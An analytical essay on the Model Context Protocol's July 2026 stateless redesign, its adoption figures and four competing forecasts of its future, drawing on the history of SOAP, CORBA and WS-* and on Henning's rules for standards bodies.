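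The session caused trouble for busy services. Such a service runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests among them. If copy A issued the session identifier and the next request went to copy B, copy B had no record of the session. Operators had to always send each client to the same copy or store the sessions where all the copies could read them. With the session gone, any copy can answer any request.

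| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | Handshake | Nothing (a `server/discover` request is optional) |
| Link between calls | Session identifier in a header | Identifiers that the model passes as arguments |
| Who can answer | The copy that opened the session, or any with access to a shared store | Any copy |
| Name of the tool | In the message body | In the body and in a header |
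| News of changed tools | Notification over an open connection | Expiry time on the list, with notifications optional |
| Question to the user during a call | Sent over an open connection | Returned as a result, after which the client repeats the call |

Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, writes that the move to stateless MCP made clients and servers much easier to write. He had tried to build the Datasette server about three times before, but only the version he built under the new specification felt ready to release.

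The simplification makes it harder to recover from calls that fail midway. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client can no longer resume a broken response and must resend the request under a new identifier. Suppose a tool issues a refund, and the connection breaks after the money has moved but before the reply arrives. The repeated request looks like a new one, so the customer could get two refunds unless the tool has its own safeguard, such as an order number that it accepts only once.

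### Handles, cached lists and repeated calls

Many tasks still need some memory between calls. An online shop has to know which basket an item belongs in. In the July version, the server gives the model an explicit handle, a piece of text that identifies the basket:

```
create_basket()                          ->  basket_id: "bsk_a1b2c3"
add_item(basket_id: "bsk_a1b2c3", ...)
```

In MCP, the handle is ordinary text in one result and an ordinary argument in the next call, a method plain HTTP APIs have long used. The protocol's maintainers found that it worked better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another. However, the model has to copy the handle correctly. The specification advises servers to check the caller's permission on every call, since knowing a basket's handle should not give access to it. If the server has no login, the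 handle works like a password, so it should be hard to guess and should expire. The tool's description should mention the expiry ("baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity"), because the model reads the description when deciding whether to create a basket.

A second change lets clients keep a copy of the tool list. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* rules, each list comes with a lifetime in milliseconds. If the lifetime is 300,000, or five minutes, a client that fetches the list at 12:00 can reuse it until 12:05 without contacting the server. After that, it fetches the list again when it next needs it. The lifetime is a hint, and the server's operator may change the tools sooner. Each list also has a scope, public or private. A server whose list depends on the user's permissions should mark it private, because a shared cache may show a public list to anyone.

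Servers should also return their tools in the same order each time. Companies that run language models can store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when the next prompt begins with the same text. If the tool definitions arrived in a new order, the text would differ and the model would have to process it again.

The most intricate of the changes is the multi round-trip request, for calls that need something from the user partway through. Previously, the server sent its question over a connection that both sides kept open. The maintainers' example is a tool that is about to delete three files. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), it now works like this:

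1. The client calls the tool.
2. The server does not delete anything yet. It returns a result of type `input_required`, with the question "Delete 3 files?" and a block of text called `requestState`, which records how far the work has got.
3. The host shows the question, and the user agrees.
4. The client sends the original call again under a new identifier, with the user's answer and an exact copy of `requestState`.
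5. Any copy of the server reads both and deletes the files.

No copy of the server has to remember the first request, because everything it needs comes back in the second. However, `requestState` passes through the client, which could alter it. In the maintainers' release-candidate example, it is merely encoded, and decodes to `{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}`. If a server accepted this without a check, a malicious client could obtain approval to delete files a, b and c and then substitute three others. Servers must therefore protect the text, for example with a cryptographic signature, wherever it affects what the server does or who can access what. They should also tie it to one user and one request and make it expire quickly. A client could still use the same approval twice, so a server that must prevent this has to keep its own record.

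Multi round-trip requests also let a service's operator ask for consent without relying entirely on the host to judge what is sensitive. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, welcomed the change because Supabase's MCP server already ran without sessions and could not easily ask such questions before. The company plans to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data. The server still depends on the host to put the question to a person and send back the answer.

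The July release also deprecated several older features, including one that let a server request text from the host's model. As of their 22 August 2026 roadmap, Soria Parra and Delimarsky were still planning the next version. Later posts on the Model Context Protocol blog covered a more regular release schedule, an extension for moving files between clients and tools, and full support in the official Ruby library.

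### How many people use MCP

Most figures for MCP's adoption count downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. On 28 July 2026, the MCP blog reported close to half a billion downloads a month across the four main SDKs. The TypeScript and Python SDKs had each passed one billion downloads in total. Anthropic's announcement on the same day reported more than 400 million downloads a month, four times the level at the start of the year.

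These numbers show that a great many software projects include MCP code, but they don't measure how many people use it or how often. Many downloads of any popular library come from automated systems that rebuild and test software from scratch whenever programmers change it. A project that does this 40 times a day for 21 working days can download the SDK 840 times a month without making one useful tool call, while a company can download it once and answer a million calls. Programs also download libraries that other libraries depend on, whether or not they use them.

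Downloads don't always follow programmers' interest. Willison remembers a huge spike of interest in MCP through much of 2025, before agents that could run commands themselves partly eclipsed it. The fourfold growth in downloads came later, in 2026. By the end of July, Willison was returning to MCP, partly because its tools are easier to audit and control than an agent with open access to the internet.

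Few figures come close to measuring actual use. Anthropic reports that Claude's connector directory lists over 950 MCP servers and that millions of people use them every day. Counting users is more informative than counting downloads, but this figure covers a single host, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by server. Neither July announcement gives a total number of tool calls.

The most specific figure comes from Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software. Austin Parker, its director of AI strategy, said that agents now make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries on its service, and credited "fantastic adoption of MCP". The figure reflects actual use, but it comes from one company whose customers are mostly programmers, and it appeared in an endorsement that MCP's maintainers chose to publish. Parker also did not say how many of the agents' queries came through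 MCP.

Unlike Amazon's split between SOAP and plain HTTP, these figures don't compare MCP with an alternative. Many companies could now make that comparison because they run both an MCP server and an ordinary API that agents could call directly. Data from one of them on how agents divide their requests between the two would be better evidence of MCP's standing than higher download counts.

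## Four views of what the history suggests

SOAP lost the public web despite backing from the big software vendors, so MCP's popularity doesn't guarantee that it will last. People who compare the two protocols have reached four conclusions. Some expect MCP to fail for the same reasons SOAP did. Others expect it to last, but only inside organisations. Polleres and colleagues think language models supply something the earlier schemes lacked. And some programmers argue that a model capable of using a common layer could also manage without one. Each conclusion rests on a different account of what went wrong in the 2000s and implies a prediction that could turn out false.

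### MCP will fail as SOAP did

Julien Simon, in *Why MCP's Disregard for 40 Years of RPC Best Practices Will Burn Enterprises*, argues that each generation of remote-call systems added features because companies had suffered without them, and that MCP's designers left most of these features out to make the protocol easy to adopt. He was writing about the version of June 2025. MCP's maintainers have since dealt with some of his complaints, as the Model Context Protocol list of changes for July 2026 shows:

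| System, with Simon's date | What it contributed | His complaint about MCP in 2025 | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX RPC, 1982 | One format for numbers on all machines, and type checks before a program runs | Type checks only while the program runs, if at all | Richer schemas, but no earlier check |
| CORBA, 1991 | Matching code for every language from one description | A separate implementation in each language | Still separate |
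| REST, 2000 | Any server can answer any request, and clients can reuse replies | Sessions, and no rules for reuse | No sessions, and an expiry time on lists |
| SOAP, 2000 | Detailed contracts, and security tokens inside messages | Basic schemas, and login support only from March 2025 | Stricter login rules |
| gRPC, 2016 | Tracing of a request across services, and deadlines for calls | Neither | A convention for tracing, nothing on deadlines |

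Of the complaints, the one about tracing has the clearest practical consequences. Simon describes an agent that makes 20 tool calls across five services to answer a customer's question and gets the answer wrong. If all five services log the same identifier for that question, an engineer can pull up the whole chain and see which call failed. Otherwise the engineer has to piece it together from five sets of logs. Simon has done both kinds of search and puts the first at 30 minutes and the second at three days. MCP clients now have an agreed place in each request for identifiers from OpenTelemetry, a widely used monitoring standard, but this helps only if every service's operator records them.

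Other gaps remain. A company still can't learn from MCP which department's tools ran up a $50,000 bill for model use, and an operator can still change a tool's inputs without giving the tool a new version number. But Simon overstates the case in places. He calls MCP's messages schemaless, although every tool has an input schema. He also claims that engineers can't reliably match a response to its request, although the response repeats the request's identifier.

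Simon argues that the gaps lead to failure because companies fill them in different ways. One team picks a third-party login library, another picks a different one, and their tools may not work together. Large companies and software vendors then write private solutions, and "the fragmentation that MCP aimed to prevent will still emerge". SOAP's history fits this argument badly. Its vendors supplied detailed contracts, security, transactions and much else on Simon's list, and many complaints about complexity followed. He grants that MCP need not become CORBA, but he lists fifteen things it still needs, including binary messages, spending quotas and workflow.

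Steven Sinofsky makes a similar forecast from a business perspective. He began his career at Microsoft writing middleware, which is software that connects many products on one side to many on the other so that neither side depends on a single supplier. In *MCP - It's Hot, But Will It Win?*, an essay for the newsletter Hardcore Software, he describes MCP as a classic middleware strategy and warns that such projects rarely succeed.

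One of his reasons is that platforms have grown. Around 1989 he could write a single layer over Windows, DOS, the Mac and OS/2 because each had about 150 core operations, which he knew by heart. Apple's iOS now has 250,000. A layer that offers everything its platforms offer needs a development team as large as all of theirs combined, and a layer that offers less limits the products built on it. This applies only partly to MCP, which doesn't define any business operations itself. A server for refunds lists whatever refund operations its operator chooses, so MCP's maintainers don't have to keep up with every operator's features.

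His argument about incentives does apply. Slack would gladly show its users data from Workday, which sells personnel software. Workday has less to gain from supplying data to another company's product, because users there would never see Workday's new features and could more easily switch to a rival. Sinofsky expects companies in that position to pledge support sincerely and then lose interest, while second- and third-ranked competitors sign up eagerly, hoping to win customers.

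He expects one of two outcomes. In the first, everyone uses MCP, nobody makes much money from it directly, and every vendor adds its own features. In the second, everyone uses it except one key platform. He thinks middleware can still do well if its makers take on so much of the work that it becomes a platform itself. Okta, which manages employees' logins, became a market leader this way. Microsoft expected other software makers to write complicated code to connect to its user directory, and Okta did that work for them without Microsoft's help. Google's Chrome won over users and developers, although nobody pays for a browser.

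Sinofsky's forecast is hard to refute as it stands, because "everyone" and "everyone but one" cover most of what could happen to a popular protocol. The big cloud companies aren't obvious holdouts so far. On the Model Context Protocol blog, managers and engineers from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft all endorsed the July 2026 release. A holdout could still appear among the companies that sell applications.

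A riskier prediction combines Simon's argument about fragmentation with Sinofsky's about reluctant vendors. Google closed its SOAP search service to new users a little over seven years after Microsoft published SOAP, and the same interval after MCP's release ends in early 2032. If MCP follows the same course, by then a server written only to the public specification will no longer work properly in the main hosts, or at least one dominant application company will be withholding its best features from outside agents. If neither has happened, Simon and Sinofsky will have been wrong.

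### MCP will last, but inside organisations

In the mid-2000s, bloggers were declaring SOAP dead because Flickr, del.icio.us and other popular sites did without it. Mike Champion, who worked on XML at Microsoft, told them in *SOAP is Dead* to look at large companies instead. He pointed out that a photo site's users have only a browser to connect to, so plain HTTP is the obvious way to reach them. SOAP's extra headers would have been useless there. A header can specify guaranteed delivery, but only software at both ends can provide it, and home computers lacked that software.

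A bank or an insurer does have such software, often in several incompatible kinds. Two vendors' products for passing messages between a company's systems could share a programming interface and still fail to read each other's messages, and WS-* was meant to make them work together. Champion also gave a simpler example from a previous job, where people needed to move data between an old mainframe program and an Excel spreadsheet. A wizard generated a WSDL description of the mainframe program's operations, and the SOAP support in Microsoft Office used it to connect Excel to the program. Purists could call this a reinvention of CORBA, he wrote, but they would have to explain to the people whose work it made easier why that was bad.

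Champion borrowed a distinction from the book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Sustaining innovations improve what established customers already use, whereas disruptive ones start out simpler or cheaper and often find their first customers elsewhere. Champion considered WS-* a sustaining innovation. He thought something built on plain XML and HTTP might well replace it eventually, but he didn't expect banks to switch first, and he thought there were plenty of niches for both.

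Champion admitted that he had little first-hand knowledge of whether SOAP was thriving in big companies, and his employer sold the tools. But SOAP's survival there two decades later supports his view. In smj-edison's 2025 discussion, someone who works in corporate IT reported "a ton of SOAP" in connections to other companies' systems. A programmer in industrial automation reported still dealing all the time with a factory standard that runs on DCOM. Another participant said that COM, the Windows component system beneath DCOM, "just failed to conquer the whole world".

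Those SOAP connections between companies show that a common layer can work beyond a company's own network. An insurer and its supplier have a contract, so they can agree on login rules, give notice of changes and name people to call when something breaks. A public service has no such arrangements with a stranger. The premise here is that a common layer works where somebody has authority over both ends, or where the two ends have an agreement.

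chrlschn (2026), in *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!*, makes the equivalent case for MCP. At Motion, the software company where chrlschn works, programmers ignored the vendors who tried to sell them MCP products and wrote small wrappers around ordinary APIs. chrlschn still thinks MCP has little to offer a programmer working alone. An MCP server can run on the programmer's own laptop next to the agent, but a simple command-line program, which an agent runs by typing a command, usually does the same job with less trouble.

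The balance changes when a company runs one server for everybody. Suppose 50 developers' agents need 20 services, each with a secret key. If each developer keeps their own copies, up to 1,000 copies of keys are stored on laptops. A central server can hold the 20 keys itself and give each developer a personal login, which an administrator can cancel when that person leaves. The company can also see which tools people use and which ones fail. MCP servers can supply standard instructions and documents as well as tools ("prompts" and "resources" in the protocol's terms), so every team's agents read the current version of, say, the security rules.

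None of this strictly requires MCP. A company could put an ordinary web API in front of the keys, and chrlschn concedes that it could collect usage data from command-line tools with more work. But Claude Code, Codex, VS Code and other agent programs can already connect to an MCP server after a change of settings, which saves real work for a company whose teams use several of them. Microsoft sells a similar product, Foundry, which gathers tools behind a single MCP address with central control of identity and monitoring. Tina Schuchman, who runs its engineering, described this in the July 2026 announcement.

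The prediction is that in the early 2030s companies will still run MCP for their own staff and for partners they have agreements with, but agents will rarely use a service that no person has connected for them. The first part is wrong if companies replace their internal MCP servers within a few years. The second is wrong if agents come to use unfamiliar companies' servers routinely, the way people follow links to websites they have never visited. Millions of people use the servers in Claude's directory each day, but this doesn't test the second part, because those people connected their accounts in advance.

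### Language models are the reader that WSDL lacked

Polleres, who worked on the formal service descriptions of the 2000s, and colleagues find little that is fundamentally new in MCP. They think the novelty is the language model, which can find, combine and match services, work that programmers used to do.

For example, suppose someone who owns 300 Disney shares asks an assistant whether they are worth more than €10,000. The assistant has a stock-quote tool that needs a ticker symbol and returns prices in dollars, and a currency tool from a different provider. The model works out that Disney's symbol is DIS, gets a price of $34.50 and calculates a total of $10,350. It then fetches the exchange rate, and at 0.90 euros to the dollar the shares are worth €9,315, so the answer is no. The two providers don't need to know about each other for this to work. Under SOAP, a programmer had to foresee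 that question, or one like it, and write code for the steps.

The same example illustrates the reservations of Polleres and colleagues. If the quote tool's description leaves out the currency, the model may read 10,350 as euros and answer yes. The schema allows any number, neither tool reports an error, and the user sees only a confident answer. A programmer could make the same mistake, but another programmer could find it by reading the code. A model's reasons for choosing one of several similar tools, or for how it combines them, are difficult to inspect.

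They also doubt that agents do much discovery. Agents mostly choose from a fixed set of tools that someone has already connected, which makes finding a service trivial, and Polleres and colleagues rate the registries for agent tools as less developed than UDDI was. Some mismatches go beyond message formats. A user's goal may differ from anything a service offers, or one service may answer at once while another reports back hours later. Researchers in the 2000s tried to bridge such gaps too, and it is an open question whether language models can.

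FIPA, an earlier family of standards for communication between software agents, suggests a simpler explanation for MCP's progress. Its messages came with formal statements of their preconditions and effects, based on a logic of beliefs, desires and intentions. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) reports that even agents that followed these standards needed extra private agreements before they could work together. It concludes that plain web standards such as HTTP and JSON-RPC beat heavyweight systems built specially for agents. That fits MCP's success, but REST also used plain web standards, and it won without giving software the ability to use an unfamiliar service. The paper's conclusion therefore helps explain adoption but not how software could gain that ability.

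Anil Dash, who worked on open web standards with the teams behind LiveJournal and Movable Type, doesn't think MCP has to be good. In *MCP is the coming of Web 2.0 2.0*, Dash (2025) calls the specification "kinda mid" and very nearly a vague set of ideas. He thinks the important event was OpenAI's decision to support a competitor's protocol. He argues that slightly under-specified protocols win on the web when all the players adopt them quickly, and that companies only do harm by trying to improve on the common version. He cites HTML as proof, calling it a "garbage spec" on which people built the whole web.

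Dash writes about adoption and Polleres and colleagues about comprehension, but their arguments support each other. A vague specification does less damage when its reader can guess what was meant, as people did with badly made web pages. A SOAP program could not guess, so one wrongly named element could stop it. A language model often can, which lets MCP server operators be sloppy in ways that writers of WSDL documents could not, though the model can also guess wrong, as with the euros.

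Dash's own career shows the risk of relying on adoption alone. He helped build a product that used social networks' APIs to let people analyse their activity on those networks. The networks shut off those APIs, and the company went under. As with Workday and Slack, the obstacle was commercial. Dash hopes that programmers used to open access will insist on keeping it. He also thinks MCP's security risks are enormous, and doubts that anyone will fix them before some egregious violations attract bad press.

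If the new reader is what matters, a model should be able to use a server that appeared after its training about as well as a familiar one, with ordinary descriptions and no preparation by the host's programmers. Success rates should also rise as models improve, even if the protocol stays the same. The claim fails if companies with much better models still have to write special instructions or connecting code for each new service, because programmers will then still be doing the work that SOAP left to them, in a different form.

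### A capable model needs no common layer

The commenter who asked MCP's supporters in March 2025 whether SOAP "ever" went well also asked why every provider shouldn't publish a JavaScript library and let the model write code against it, as human programmers do. The commenter then asked why anyone needs to prepare a machine-readable description for AI if it is as good at writing API clients as people claim.

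A programmer connects to an unfamiliar service by reading its documentation and writing a client, which the commenter considered close to the simplest task in software, hardly more than translating a document. The commenter argued that a model that can do this doesn't need an MCP server, and that a model that can't shouldn't be trusted with the long chains of reasoning that people want agents to carry out.

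The main objection was reliability. One reply called the success rate impractically low, because real APIs come with wrong documentation, broken addresses and very difficult logins, and somebody has to fix these problems before a model calls the APIs. The sceptic answered that people who write a wrong manual can write a wrong MCP description too. That's fair, but whoever maintains an MCP server has to find each fault only once, whereas a model that starts from the manual every time can keep running into the same fault unless it saves the client it wrote. Another reply compared the proposal to telling someone who wants to check their email to build an email program first.

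People in the thread also discussed permissions, and some preferred a few known commands to a model allowed to write and run anything. One participant objected that users of language models don't want to be confined to an approved list. Another strongly disagreed and wanted absolute control over the tools their agent could reach.

The argument about cost came from a commenter who had tested formats for a model's calls the year before. The most compact format often went wrong. Two thirds of the prompt explained the format and gave examples, and the project needed a model three times as expensive as planned. The commenter argued that companies now train their models on MCP calls, so developers can skip the explanation, which matters most for small, cheap models.

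These replies date from early 2025, and the one about reliability has held up worst. Willison (2026) defends MCP in *Comment*, posted in September, but grants that a full terminal agent (one that runs commands on a computer), such as Claude Code or Codex, has almost no reason to use it if the agent has unrestricted internet access, because it can call the APIs directly.

Armin Ronacher (2025), in *Tools: Code Is All You Need*, adds that writing code is often better even when MCP works, because with MCP each result normally passes back through the model before the next call. Ronacher wanted to convert a blog from one text format to another, but didn't trust a model to rewrite hundreds of posts without changing some of the words. Instead, he had it write scripts to convert the posts, compare the old pages with the new, and summarize the differences. The model improved the scripts on ten posts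 until few differences remained and then ran them on everything, which took about half an hour. The model's share of the work was roughly the same for 15 posts as for 150, and Ronacher could review the method instead of every result.

Ronacher makes an exception for tasks that need judgement at every step, such as navigating an unfamiliar website, because code can't easily replace that judgement. But if the programmer already knows the site, the model can write one script that clicks through it hundreds of times. He thinks MCP is "actually pretty great when it works" but sees its present form as a dead end for large-scale automation.

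Conffab's *MCP is dead. Long live the CLI* (2026) excerpts an essay by Eric Holmes that takes this position. Holmes argues that models are already good at using command-line interface (CLI) tools because their training data included millions of manual pages, forum answers and scripts. If he tells Claude to run `gh pr view 123`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, it just works. chrlschn agrees about well-known tools but not about others. To use a company's private flight-booking command, an agent must first read its help text, which lists the same origin, destination and date parameters as an MCP schema would, but with less structure.

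A model also can't work from API documentation when a company has no external API. In a later discussion on the same forum, a commenter who runs the MCP team at OpenAI wrote that practically every company is building an MCP server, including many without an external API.

The objection about permission has held up best. Willison writes that unless a host's makers give an agent unrestricted internet access, they will want to control which services it can reach, keep secret keys away from it, give users a sensible way to connect new services, and log what happens. MCP makes each of these easier. In June 2026 Willison had already quoted a comment by Sean Lynch that goes further. Lynch argues that the valuable part of MCP is that it keeps the login process away from the agent, and that its ideal form may be "just an auth gateway for the API and nothing else". That would still be a common layer,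 but a much thinner one than SOAP's makers intended, since the model would learn what the service does from the service's own documentation.

If capable models don't need the layer, agents that can choose between MCP and ordinary APIs will send a smaller share of their requests through MCP as models improve, and service operators will eventually stop maintaining separate MCP servers. A company that runs both kinds of interface could track that share in its logs, as long as it counts only agents that are free to write and run code, since some hosts permit only MCP. If the share holds steady or grows, Holmes's side is wrong.

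### Where the views part

The four positions disagree about complexity, change, understanding, trust and cost, and on each of these evidence can help.

Simon thinks MCP leaves out too much, Dash thinks the gaps hardly matter, and a participant in the March 2025 thread thought it already had too much structure. That commenter pointed to Gopher, an early rival of the web with strict rules on how a site had to work and look. The web had few rules, so sites varied widely, users kept what they liked, and Gopher lost. It remains unclear whether a standard fails because its makers leave out too much or add too much, and whether the answer depends on who the makers are.

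Programmers also disagree about how much a service may change under its callers. Steve Krouse, whom Willison quotes, calls a normal API a promise to developers, because breaking it can force someone to get up at two in the morning to fix their code. He argues that an MCP server's operators have made no such promise to a model that rereads the tool definitions. Simon lists this freedom to change tools as a defect. MCP's maintainers now give at least twelve months' notice before they remove a feature of the protocol, but this doesn't bind the people who run servers. The important question is whether a model notices when a tool keeps its name and inputs but starts to do something different.

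Polleres and colleagues and those who expect SOAP's history to repeat itself disagree about whether AI models can understand services. If a model can use an unfamiliar service correctly from its description, the main reason SOAP never let programs find and combine services by themselves is gone, but much less has changed if the model succeeds only with services that someone has prepared for it.

Champion's banks and chrlschn's engineering teams don't need a way to judge strangers, because an administrator has already decided whom to trust. But before an agent on the open internet sends a customer's details to a company its own firm has never dealt with, someone has to vouch for that company, and someone has to be accountable if it turns out to be a fraud.

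Resource use is the easiest of the five to measure. A common layer takes up space in the model's context window and has to be built and maintained. Direct calls require reading documentation, writing and running code, and having some way to contain the code when it does damage. Ronacher suggests a quick experiment in which an agent does a GitHub task through MCP and then the same task through the `gh` command, to compare how much of the context window each one uses.

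## Complexity, and who writes the standard

Simon faults MCP for what it leaves out, but the usual complaint about CORBA and SOAP is that committees put too much in them. Henning made the fullest case for this in his 2006 history of CORBA, which ends with three rules for making better standards. We can also check MCP against these rules.

### Henning's diagnosis of CORBA

Henning's main example is CORBA's object adapter, the part of a server that connects incoming calls to the code that answers them. Its interface description runs to more than 200 lines. He thought that about 30 lines would have done the same job and that the rest only made programs harder to write. He also considered several early add-on services, including those for life cycles and collections, useless. The description language also included number types that some programming languages lacked. For example, a C++ server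 can send 3,000,000,000 as an unsigned integer, but Java's ordinary integers stop at about 2.1 billion, so a Java client may read it as −1,294,967,296.

Henning blamed the OMG's procedure. Members voted to ask for a specification, companies submitted drafts, and members voted again. When there were several drafts, members commonly asked the companies to merge them instead of picking one. The merged specification had the features of every draft, and some that made sense alone interfered with each other. A large vendor could hold up the vote until its favourite feature was included. The OMG also didn't require anyone to build a working version first, and several times it published standards that turned out to be partly or wholly impossible to implement.

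His rules follow from this:

1. Standardise only what already works in practice, and leave innovation out.
2. Approve nothing without a reference implementation, a working program that proves the thing can be built.
3. Approve nothing until people have used it in a few projects of realistic complexity.

Henning thought open-source projects already came closer to this than consortia did, because a single expert or a small group could reject a change. RedMonk's *The Fine Line Between Crowd-Sourcing and Crap-Sourcing* drew a similar lesson from his article and advised companies to wait for running code and users before convening a committee.

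By 2006 Henning was chief scientist of ZeroC, whose product Ice competed with CORBA, and he didn't print the 30-line version for readers to compare. That alone doesn't discredit his account, since he had also spent seven years as a CORBA insider. The bigger problem is that his own evidence doesn't all point to excess complexity. CORBA lacked workable security and a good way to upgrade a server without replacing its clients at the same time. Henning calls these gaps showstoppers for online commerce, which means many customers rejected CORBA because it lacked features they needed. DCOM also failed, though Microsoft designed it without a committee.

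### The S in SOAP

The best-known attack on SOAP's complexity is a comic dialogue. Lacey, in *The S stands for Simple*, wrote it while working at Burton Group, a research firm whose staff had split into a REST camp and a SOAP camp. A developer whose boss wants him to "SOAP-enable" the company keeps going back to a cheerful character called SOAP Guy, and each time the right way to write a message has changed. With the stock quote, the three styles look roughly like this:

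```
RPC/encoded
  <GetLastTradePrice>
    <symbol type="string">DIS</symbol>
  </GetLastTradePrice>

Document/literal
  <TradePriceRequest>
    <tickerSymbol>DIS</tickerSymbol>
  </TradePriceRequest>

Wrapped document/literal
  <GetLastTradePrice>
    <tickerSymbol>DIS</tickerSymbol>
  </GetLastTradePrice>
```

At first the body is a procedure call, with a type on each value. Then SOAP Guy insists that SOAP was never about procedure calls, and that the body is a document that has to match an XML schema. That leaves nothing in the body to name the operation. Most people put the name in an HTTP header, though no specification told them to, and toolkits disagreed about how to handle it. The wrapped style puts the name back as the outermost element, so the third message looks very much like the first. SOAP Guy admits that no specification defines this style either, and that Microsoft seemed to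 be using it and everyone else copied it.

Lacey favoured REST and was writing satire, but the vendors' own actions support the charge that SOAP was ambiguous. If a broker's toolkit sends the plain document style and the quote company's toolkit expects the wrapped one, the call fails, even though each vendor can defend its choice as legitimate SOAP. To deal with this, the industry set up another body, the Web Services Interoperability organisation (WS-I), which published "profiles" that narrowed the choices. WS-I's *Simple SOAP Binding Profile Version 1.0* (2004) combines existing specifications with "clarifications and amendments" to them. Lacey's developer concludes that the specifications were so bad that they needed a standards body to standardise the standards, and learns that a WS-I toolkit will work as long as he avoids 80% of XML Schema.

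Committees are a poor explanation for these problems. Small groups of companies wrote SOAP 1.1 and WSDL 1.1, which left so much open, and W3C published them only as notes. W3C's own committee tracked working implementations of SOAP 1.2 before approving it, roughly in line with Henning's second rule. By the time it finished, most of Amazon's API users had already chosen plain HTTP.

Two of SOAP's designers, Don Box and Dave Winer, had argued over the same problem in public in 2001. Box had written that SOAP made no sense without something like WSDL. Fredrik Lundh, who had written a SOAP library for Python, objected that plenty of people used SOAP happily without WSDL. Box answered that people who only wrote scripts were probably missing nothing, but that strictly typed languages such as Java left too much room for misinterpretation unless a program could read the types. On 31 March, Winer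 (2001) told Box that whenever he saw a layer in software he asked whether he could collapse it. "Until it's simple and efficient no one gets it", he wrote, adding that it could get horribly complex once it was in. He asked Box why the SOAP world was "perpetually at the starting gate". Box (2001) replied the same day, accusing Winer of trying to splinter the specification and wishing him success with XML-RPC.

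Henning expects a badly designed standard to fail sooner or later. Winer's narrower warning is that complexity harms a standard before people have adopted it.

### Counting WS-*

SOAP's extensions multiplied quickly. Tim Bray, one of the editors of XML, posted a list of their names in *WS Mumble* (1 April 2004). The part of the list from WS Reliable Messaging to WS-Trust has nine entries, including both WS Reliable Messaging and WS-ReliableMessaging, which are different specifications. Bray added three that the list had missed, two of which had come out the day before.

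In September, Bray (2004) used Microsoft's map of the specifications to count pages for *WS Research*. Five documents on security ran from 13 to 56 pages each, 141 in total. OASIS, a standards consortium, hosted three of them and Microsoft hosted the other two. The undated *Web Services Specifications Index Page* on Microsoft's developer site lists eight specifications for messaging and about a dozen for security.

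A post on the same site, Microsoft's *WS-\* Specifications*, answered Bray's complaints by pointing out that nobody had to use all the specifications. A programmer who needs to secure individual messages can use WS-Security and ignore the rest. This is a fair answer for one programmer, but both ends of a call must use the same parts. Twelve optional specifications allow 2^12 = 4,096 different selections. Companies used only a few of these, but each pair still had to agree on one, which a universal layer was supposed to make unnecessary.

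Some WS-\* specifications would have met Henning's first rule. WS-Enumeration, which a group of vendors published in September 2004, lets a client fetch a long list of results in chunks. Tilkov (2004), in *News from WS-\* Land, Once Again*, noted with some approval that it "essentially standardizes something that is known to work". In 2011 it became a W3C Recommendation, one of seven listed in W3C's *Seven Web Services Specifications are Recommendations*. By then the public web had long settled on plain HTTP, so following existing practice did little to help WS-Enumeration there.

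### Complex standards that succeeded

Complexity and committees aren't enough to make a standard fail. Mobile phones work, even though the specifications for their networks fill thousands of documents and rival manufacturers and operators negotiate them in a consortium. An international committee also writes the C++ standard, which runs to well over a thousand pages.

Hardly anyone has to read the mobile specifications, because a few makers of chips and network equipment deal with them. In Lacey's dialogue, SOAP Guy similarly promises the developer that tools will handle the messages for him. But the tools produce a WSDL file that his partner's tools can't read, so he has to study the messages after all. C++ programmers also face much of their language's complexity, but they put up with it because C++ has no easy substitute for some work. Amazon's outside developers could use plain HTTP instead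 of SOAP.

Complexity seems to hurt a standard when its users have to deal with that complexity and have a simpler alternative. Both conditions apply to MCP. Server authors read the specification, or at least use libraries that follow it, and most of them could publish an ordinary HTTP API instead.

### Who decides what goes into MCP

For its first eight months MCP had no formal procedure for changes. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced one on 31 July 2025, because the process that had suited a small team was showing its limits. Anyone proposing a change now writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a format that borrows from Python and Rust. Six core maintainers and two lead maintainers discuss the proposals every two weeks, and the leads can veto anything.

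Model Context Protocol's governance is close to the arrangement that Henning admired, which he described as "benevolent dictatorship". Under its rules, the lead maintainers have the title of benevolent dictator for life. No seats are reserved for companies, and maintainers take part as individuals and keep their place if they change jobs.

MCP's legal home is a consortium, though. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up around MCP, OpenAI's AGENTS.md and Block's goose (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the foundation's membership grew from fewer than 40 to more than 250 by August 2026, with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI among the backers. Under MCP's rules these companies don't vote on the specification, which is the main difference from the OMG.

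Companies can still influence a standard through the people they employ. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April that Clare Liguori, a senior engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), had joined the core maintainers, and AWS contributed one of the first official extensions. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, from Asimov's Addendum, reprints a TechCrunch report in which Zemlin of the Linux Foundation plays down the worry that a project could become the default just by shipping fastest. He points to Kubernetes, which beat other systems for running software in containers, as proof that "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control". But Kubernetes is only one favourable case, and the OMG was also supposed to be neutral.

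### Henning's rules applied to MCP

MCP's record on the first rule is mixed. Its maintainers have adopted Henning's position almost word for word. They list "Standardization over innovation" among the Model Context Protocol's design principles and favor prototypes over design by committee. Some changes have followed this approach. Several libraries were already passing tracing identifiers inside MCP requests before the July 2026 version standardized their names. MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server supply an interactive page for the host to display in the chat, grew out of an independent project called MCP-UI and OpenAI's Apps SDK, according to a copy of the release notes in Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes*.

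Other features went in too early. In March 2025 the maintainers added batching, which let a client send several requests in one message, and they removed it in June, one version later and without notice. In November 2025 they added Tasks to the core as an experiment, to let a server work on a long job while the client checks back. Once people ran it in production, the maintainers found so much to redesign that they moved it from the core to an extension in July 2026. Anyone who had built on the November design had to rewrite that code.

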